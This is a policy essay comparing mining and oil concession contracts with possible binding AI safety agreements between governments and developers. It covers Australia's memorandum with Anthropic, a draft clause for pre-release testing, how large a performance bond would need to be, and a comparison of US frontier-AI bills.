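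### Contracts that make safety laws expensive

An agreement can also do harm when both sides keep it. The Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan pipeline carries oil from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey's Mediterranean coast. In 2000 a group of oil companies led by BP signed a separate contract with each government. Each contract required the government to compensate the companies if a new law reduced the project's value. According to *BTC legal agreements*, by the campaign group The Corner House, this requirement covered health, safety and environmental laws and would last 40 years.

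Amnesty International criticised the "radical scope" of the contracts in 2003. That September the pipeline company signed a Human Rights Undertaking, which Letnar Černič (2010) examines in *Corporate Human Rights Obligations under Stabilization Clauses*. The company promised not to seek compensation when a government did what was reasonably necessary to meet its treaty obligations on human rights, labour, or health, safety and the environment. The undertaking was a deed that the company signed alone, so nobody had to renegotiate the contracts. The governments could cite the deed if the company ever sought such compensation.

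Under the undertaking, the company can still ask for compensation if a government adopts a standard stricter than the highest of those set by the EU, the World Bank and the relevant treaties. The Baku Ceyhan Campaign's *Statement in response to the BTC Human Rights Undertaking* asked why the parties didn't delete the compensation clause if the company didn't intend to use it. Deleting it would also have removed the company's protection against new taxes, which it presumably wanted to keep.

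Liberia's 2005 agreement with Mittal Steel exempted the company from later laws unless the company consented to them. After pressure from campaigners, the two sides substantially narrowed that clause in 2007.

Andrea Shemberg studied how common stabilization clauses were for the International Finance Corporation (2008), the World Bank Group's lender to companies, and for the UN's special representative on business and human rights. She found that contracts with states outside the OECD, most of whose members are rich countries, were clearly more likely than contracts with OECD members to shield investors from new social and environmental laws. *Evolving Standards on Stabilization* (2025), from the intergovernmental mining forum IGF, points out that developing countries also most need better laws. According to IISD's *Stabilization in investment contracts*, such clauses are rare in most developed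 countries and would largely be unconstitutional there.

The OECD's 2020 principles on resource contracts call for more limited use of these clauses and treat taxes separately from other laws. However, contracts signed before the principles can remain in force. IISD's *Reforming Investment Contracts* (2026) notes that a public database lists more than 3,000 contracts between states and companies, many signed before 1990.

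None of the published AI memoranda contains a stabilisation clause. But a developer that accepted binding safety duties might well ask for one in return, such as a promise that the testing rules won't change for ten years.

### Is an AI company like a mining company?

The comparison works better for data centres than for the models that run in them.

| Feature | Mine or oil field | AI data centre | AI model |
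|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move? | No | The building can't, but the chips can | Yes, it is a set of files |
| Who holds what is scarce? | The state usually owns the ore or oil | The state controls land and power; companies control the chips | The developer |
| Money sunk in the host country | Often billions | Often billions, but chips lose value quickly | Usually little |
| Can officials see a breach? | Fairly easily | They can measure power and water, but not what the computers are doing | Often not |
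| Competition between states | Strong until the company builds | Strong until the company builds, and again when it replaces the chips | Strong throughout |
| How fast the subject changes | Over decades | Over a few years | Over months |

A company planning a data centre can choose among countries with land, electricity and fast connections, so governments compete to host it much as they compete for mines. Once the data centre is built, the company can't move the building or the grid connection elsewhere. Vernon's theory would predict that the government could then ask the company for more.

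But the government's leverage shrinks as the company's investment loses value. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips that last five years. After three years the chips might be worth $2.4 billion, and the company will soon have to decide whether to buy the next set for this building or for one in another country. A government that had treated the company badly could lose that investment. If the company wants to expand on the same site, however, the government may be in a strong position again, as Mongolia was.

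The data centre may also belong to someone else. AI developers rent many of their computers, so a government that cut off a building's electricity because a developer had skipped a safety test might mostly punish the landlord. Libya got the oil when it nationalised Texaco's concessions, but a government that seized a data centre might get only the computers, because the developer could delete its models first.

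AI models fit the comparison much less well. Anthropic can serve Australian customers from computers in the United States, so it needn't have any assets in Australia that the government could seize. The scarce resource also belongs to the company rather than the state. Libya owned the oil that Texaco wanted, but Anthropic owns the models that Australia's safety institute wants to test. Australia can offer Anthropic customers, but so can many other countries.

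A developer with a finished model has sunk a lot of money into it, as a miner has into a mine. But if one country bans the model, the developer loses only that country's sales and can still sell it everywhere else. The United States is the main exception, because its export controls can restrict sales to other countries.

Time may also favour AI companies rather than states. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found that the obsolescing bargain applied poorly to industries with changing technology and global production. In such industries, bargains lose their force very slowly, and the company's relative power may even grow. AI fits that description much better than copper mining does. A government that builds its tax office around one company's model may find switching harder each year, as staff get used to the model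 and other software comes to depend on it. It could reduce this risk by using several suppliers, as long as their models remained similar enough to swap.

The speed of change also affects what parties can specify in a contract. Sonangol could order exploration wells years in advance because everyone knew that what counted as a well would not change. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster, so an AI contract has to allow for new tests, and the parties must agree on who chooses them.

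### Should governments use the comparison at all?

Critics could say that resource contracts solve a different problem. They mostly divide money, and in Chad and Western Australia the state broke its word. Governments that sign AI memoranda worry more that the company will, and that the harm will spread well beyond their borders. Vernon's theory could even mislead a minister into accepting vague terms now and planning to ask for more later, when the company might have become stronger.

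On this view, medicines are a better model. A drug company can also sell the same product in many countries, but it usually can't sell a new drug in any of them until a regulator approves it. But this works because a law requires approval, and governments without such a law for AI still have to negotiate.

Resource contracts are useful to governments negotiating with AI companies because few other fields have such a long record of states negotiating detailed duties with foreign companies that know more than they do. Negotiators can learn from the failures in that record without assuming that a model is like an oil field. Chad's experience shows that a penalty should grow with the company's revenue. The pipeline company had to add its exception for human rights and safety three years after signing. If an AI developer asked for stable rules, a government could insist on such an exception from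 the start.

The lesson about timing also applies to AI, but in a different form. A mining state can often wait until the company has built its mine before pressing for terms. A government dealing with an AI company should probably ask for safety terms earlier, while the company still wants something from it, such as permission for a data centre or a large public contract. This is more promising for countries with cheap electricity or a large market.

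Other parts of resource agreements don't carry over to AI. A contract that fixes technical duties for 40 years would be useless for AI models. Sonangol could take back land that a company had failed to drill, but a government never owned the AI model, so it can't take it back. The closest equivalent would be to stop the developer from selling the model in the government's country, which would normally require a law.

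## What would an enforceable safety agreement contain?

Clause 2.1 of the Australian Government memorandum, on technical exchanges with safety institutes, is 32 words long. A binding version would have to be longer, because it must specify which models Anthropic hands over, for how long, and what happens if Anthropic doesn't comply. It should also specify what happens if the testers find a safety problem, a question that Tech Policy Press' *The US Government’s AI Safety Gambit* raised about the American agreements of 2024. Here is one possible draft. The numbers are only examples, and lawyers would add several pages of definitions.

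1. The Commonwealth of Australia and Anthropic intend this clause to be legally binding and sign it as a deed.
2. The clause covers any new Anthropic model that beats all the company's released models on a test in the schedule. It also covers any new model that Anthropic gives to another government for testing before release.
3. Anthropic will give Australia's AI Safety Institute 30 days' access to each covered model. It will not release the model to customers or partners in any country until the 30 days are over.
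4. The institute will receive the version that Anthropic plans to release and a second version without safeguards. A day on which either version is unavailable does not count.
5. On the first day, a senior Anthropic executive will certify that the first version is the one planned for release, and will give the institute a digital fingerprint of its files.
6. If the institute reports a serious fault, Anthropic will explain in writing, before release, what it will do about it.
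7. An independent expert, whom the parties choose when they sign, will decide within seven days whether Anthropic has broken this clause. Arbitrators will hear any appeal. Either party may ask a court for an urgent order.
8. Anthropic will supply a bank guarantee. If the expert finds that it released a covered model without the promised access, or gave the institute a different model, the bank will pay the Commonwealth the full amount.
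9. Either party may leave on six months' notice. The clause still covers any model that Anthropic finishes training before the notice expires.

The rule on covered models could use computing power instead of test scores. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Such a threshold is hard to dispute, but it goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computation. Test scores track a model's abilities more closely, but a company could lower its score by running the test badly, so the institute would need the right to repeat it. The rule about other governments is included because American testers reportedly saw Mythos 5.1 before its release and British testers did not.

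A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too, so an inspector could check after the launch that Anthropic is selling the model the institute tested. The inspector would have to do this on the company's computers, because customers never receive the files. The check is also imperfect, because developers often compress a model before selling it, which changes the code, and they can alter its behaviour through its standing instructions without changing the files.

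### What would each term cost?

| Term | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to Australia | Why Anthropic might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on covered models | It can't exempt a model by calling it minor | Keeping the tests up to date | Officials might add too many tests |
| 30 days' access before release | A possible delay | Staff who are ready whenever a model is | A rival may launch first |
| Version without safeguards | The risk of a leak | Secure computers and vetted staff | A leak could help criminals |
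| Certificate and fingerprint | Fewer last-minute changes | Inspectors | A small fix could restart the 30 days |
| Written reply about faults | Engineers' time | Little | Someone could use the reply in a later lawsuit |
| Independent expert | It loses the last word | It loses the last word too | The expert may not understand the technology |
| Bank guarantee | Bank fees, and money at risk | It has to offer more in return | It might pay for an honest mistake |
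| Six months' notice | Up to six more months of testing | Anthropic can still leave | It might want to leave at once after a leak |

Anthropic would probably object most to the 30 days. It could avoid much of the delay by giving the institute access while Anthropic's own staff finish their tests, but it could no longer bring a launch forward when a competitor surprises it. Australia could soften the term by applying it only to releases in Australia. That would burden Anthropic far less, since Australia provides a small part of its sales. It would also protect Australians less, because a criminal abroad could use the model against them as soon as it went on sale elsewhere, though the institute would have some time to warn banks and power companies.

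An American order could make the promise impossible to keep. If the US government forbade Anthropic from showing a model to foreigners, as it did in June 2026, the company would have to cancel its worldwide launch or forfeit the guarantee. Anthropic would surely ask for an exception. Australia could agree to one that let the company release the model elsewhere but delayed its release in Australia until the institute had had its 30 days.

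The draft's 30 days also end whether or not the institute has finished, a weakness that would hurt Australia more than Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a proposed American framework in which CAISI must test each model but can't block it, and developers can release it once a deadline passes. How well such a rule works depends on the agency's capacity to test models before the deadline. Australia's institute, which was still being set up in May 2026, might spend most of its first 30 days learning how to run the tests.

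### How large should the bond be?

The bank guarantee is a performance bond like the one Sonangol demanded for its two wells. Its size should depend on how tempting a breach is. In the invented example used earlier for the compliance rule, a delay costs the company $200 million, it would lose $400 million if caught, and with a 0.3 chance of being caught it breaks its promise. If it also forfeits a bond of *B* million dollars, it keeps the promise when

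200 < 0.3 × (400 + *B*)

Dividing both sides by 0.3 gives 666.7 < 400 + *B*, so the bond must exceed about $267 million.

| Chance of being caught | Smallest bond that deters a breach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,600 million |
| 0.2 | $600 million |
| 0.3 | $267 million |
| 0.4 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | Almost nothing |

The required bond falls quickly as detection improves. If fingerprints and inspections raised the chance of catching a violation from 0.3 to 0.4, the company could post $167 million less. A company that intends to keep its promise should therefore prefer more inspection and a smaller bond, although it may dislike inspectors for other reasons.

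The bond matters most for hidden breaches, such as giving the institute a weaker model, so the draft covers these explicitly. If Anthropic openly skipped the tests, it would almost certainly be caught, and the $400 million in other losses would be enough to deter it without a bond.

The calculation assumes the government collects the whole bond. Angola and the Timor Sea regulator each settled for about half of what an oil company owed. If Anthropic expected to pay only half, the bond would need to be $533 million to have the same effect. The company may also become more tempted to break the agreement after signing it. If a rival's launch raised the cost of delay to $500 million, the bond would need to exceed $1.27 billion. The parties could set the bond as a share of the company's revenue, as Chad's experience suggests, and recalculate it every year.

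A court might refuse to enforce a very large bond. English and Australian judges won't enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, but that interest need not be financial. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The overstay had cost the operator nothing, but the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces. A government's interest in testing a dangerous model is much weightier. The deed should record how the parties arrived at the amount of the bond.

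### What could the government offer in return?

Anthropic gets little from this memorandum, so it has no reason to risk $267 million for it. But the memorandum indicates what the company would like. Anthropic "welcomes opportunities to engage" with the government on planning energy infrastructure, and the two sides plan to forecast what AI developers will need and to look for uses of AI in the public service. A government could offer faster grid connections, land for a data centre, public contracts, or access to public data such as anonymised health records.

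Some of these benefits are easier to take back than others. A government can decline to renew a software contract. It can also release land or electricity in stages, with each stage depending on a certificate that the company has kept its safety promises. Data are a poor choice because the government can't take them back once a company has trained a model on them. In Australia, the federal government doesn't control most decisions about land, so a state such as New South Wales might have to sign too.

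Governments can also trade expertise. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defence. OpenAI was describing the United States, and Australia has less of all of these. But expertise has an advantage over land, because the institute supplies it again with each model and so can stop supplying it after a breach.

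A benefit that the government can withdraw works like a bond. Suppose priority for a grid connection is worth $150 million to Anthropic. If the company would lose that priority after being caught breaking the agreement, the bond could fall from $267 million to $117 million. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the company thinks the minister is to withdraw the benefit. If it thinks there is only an even chance, the priority counts for $75 million, and the bond must be at least $192 million.

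There are good reasons to doubt that the minister would judge Anthropic's compliance impartially. Tim Ayres, who signed for Australia, is the minister for industry. A data centre brings jobs, and the government will have promoted it publicly, so a finding that Anthropic had broken its promise might embarrass him and endanger an investment he wants. Similarly, in Western Australia, the minister responsible for industrial development approves Alcoa's mining plans. A government may also come to depend more on a company as it gives that company more.

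*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight must not write the rules. ARI has developers in mind, but the argument also applies to an investment ministry. The draft clause therefore has an expert decide whether there has been a breach, and the bank then pays without waiting for the minister. Who pays the expert also matters, as the experiment with auditors in Gujarat showed. The bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result. That helps, but an auditor may still hope that a satisfied client will hire it again. The two parties could instead pay the expert a fixed fee in advance for the whole term.

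Australia could follow the current memorandum's rule against preferential treatment by offering the same benefits to every developer that accepts the same duties. This would also make the government less dependent on one partner.

### Secrets, competitors and publication

A developer's worst fear about testing is probably theft, because someone who copied a model's files could run it without paying and without safeguards. Anthropic could keep the files on its own computers and give the institute remote access, but Anthropic's staff might then see the test questions. The institute may not want that if the questions draw on secret intelligence or if Anthropic could train its next model on them.

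FRONTIER's July text lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. For the specialists who assess the largest developers, it allows only restrictions that are reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and their reports must describe any restriction that mattered. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could protect its files, but the public would learn if security restrictions had kept the testers from doing their job.

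Testers could also work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and has begun working with some. Anthropic could therefore hardly claim that close outside scrutiny is impossible, though it might reasonably want a say over which foreign officials it admits. It would also expect Australia to accept some liability for a leak. Australia would want a cap on that liability, since a stolen model might be worth more than the institute's budget.

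If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agreed to wait for the institute's tests, a competition regulator might ask whether they had colluded to delay new products. Even a small risk of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating on safety. Australia could reduce that risk by signing a separate contract with each developer and keeping each one's launch dates secret from the others. Australia's competition regulator can also authorise an arrangement in advance if the public benefits outweigh the harm. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats. Extending similar protection to safety testing would be a modest change.

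If each company signs a separate contract, the first to sign may fall behind the others. Anthropic could ask for the clause to take effect only once two of its main rivals have signed similar ones. This is a fair request, but it would let those rivals decide whether Australia gets any testing. If the contract also set a date after which the clause applies regardless, the rivals could delay testing but not block it.

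The government should publish the agreement, apart from details of the tests and the security arrangements. Journalists and employees can report a breach only if they know what the company promised. If secrecy lowered the company's chance of being caught from 0.3 to 0.2, the bond in the example would have to rise from $267 million to $600 million. Anthropic may still have legitimate secrets in the text. Under FRONTIER, a developer that blacks out part of a report must describe the kind of information removed, justify removing it, and give the regulator the full version. An agreement could adopt the same rule.

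### Existing proposals for binding commitments

Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time" its voluntary steps in this direction. Australia could offer to put those steps into a contract. Because Anthropic already takes them voluntarily, it would give up only its freedom to stop.

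Anthropic's lawyers might still say no. The company's draft bill, leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The thresholds are similar to those in FRONTIER and California's SB 53. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER overall and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

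In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions, one of which goes much further than a testing contract. It is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier AI together. They would start with an agreement on a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and later bring in the remaining projects. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company alone. As partners, governments wouldn't have to ask for access to the model. But they would also have a stake in its success, so the risk that they are lenient on safety could be greater than with a grid connection.

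*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a deal between states, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training. Because the parties don't trust each other, the deal relies heavily on verification, including tracking AI chips. A state and a company could also rely on verification instead of trust. The present memorandum doesn't require any checks, which makes sense only if the two sides trust each other completely or expect very little from the agreement.

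Many campaigners don't want agreements with companies at all. In September 2026 ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a law under which standards could be raised but never lowered, and which would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Even OpenAI has endorsed compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

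### What a law can do that a contract can't

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026.

| Bill | Stage | Who examines the models or developers | Power over a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block it | Most measures wait 18 months |
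| MONITOR | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December | Independent organisations | No release without approval | No Republican sponsor |
| FRONTIER | Introduced in July, since revised | Private organisations with a government licence | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would apply to developers that never agreed to anything. A contract with Anthropic doesn't bind a more careless rival, which may gain customers while Anthropic waits for its tests. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced MONITOR, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that embedded monitors need legislation so that every company must have them. A company also can't withdraw from a law on six months' notice. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE AI's sponsors, wants to make sure that "Americans' safety never depends on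 a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A contract could in theory let a government veto a release, much as OpenAI's memorandum with California lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt one. Few companies would sell such a right to a foreign government. SAFE AI would go beyond releases by having its evaluators test models before the developer uses them internally and by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve.

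Under the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, then for 90 days on a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process would be fairer than the treatment Anthropic received in June 2026. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this process, so they would have less discretion than they do now.

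Ignoring such an order could cost $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days, and a wilful breach would be a crime. FRONTIER's ordinary fines are much smaller. A developer that shut out its assessors for 30 days would owe at most $30 million for that violation, but in the example above it could save $200 million. The attorney general can also ask a judge for an order under parts of the bill, which may deter a company more than the fine.

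Laws need capable officials as much as contracts do. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill sets up its new regulator in a single line of the definitions. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* defends private assessors partly because the industry's specialists have more capacity than the government. SAFE AI's public evaluators would be more independent, but the Commerce Department would have to compete for them with the companies they examine. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of it wouldn't apply until September 2028, whereas Australia and Anthropic could sign a deed in a few weeks.

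The main reason for Australia to want a contract is enforcement overseas rather than speed. Australia can regulate what Anthropic sells to Australians, but it can't send inspectors to an office in San Francisco. If it fined a developer that had no assets in Australia, an American court would probably refuse to collect the fine, since courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties. But more than 170 countries, including the United States, have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with few exceptions. A guarantee from an Australian bank is simpler still, because the money is already in the country.
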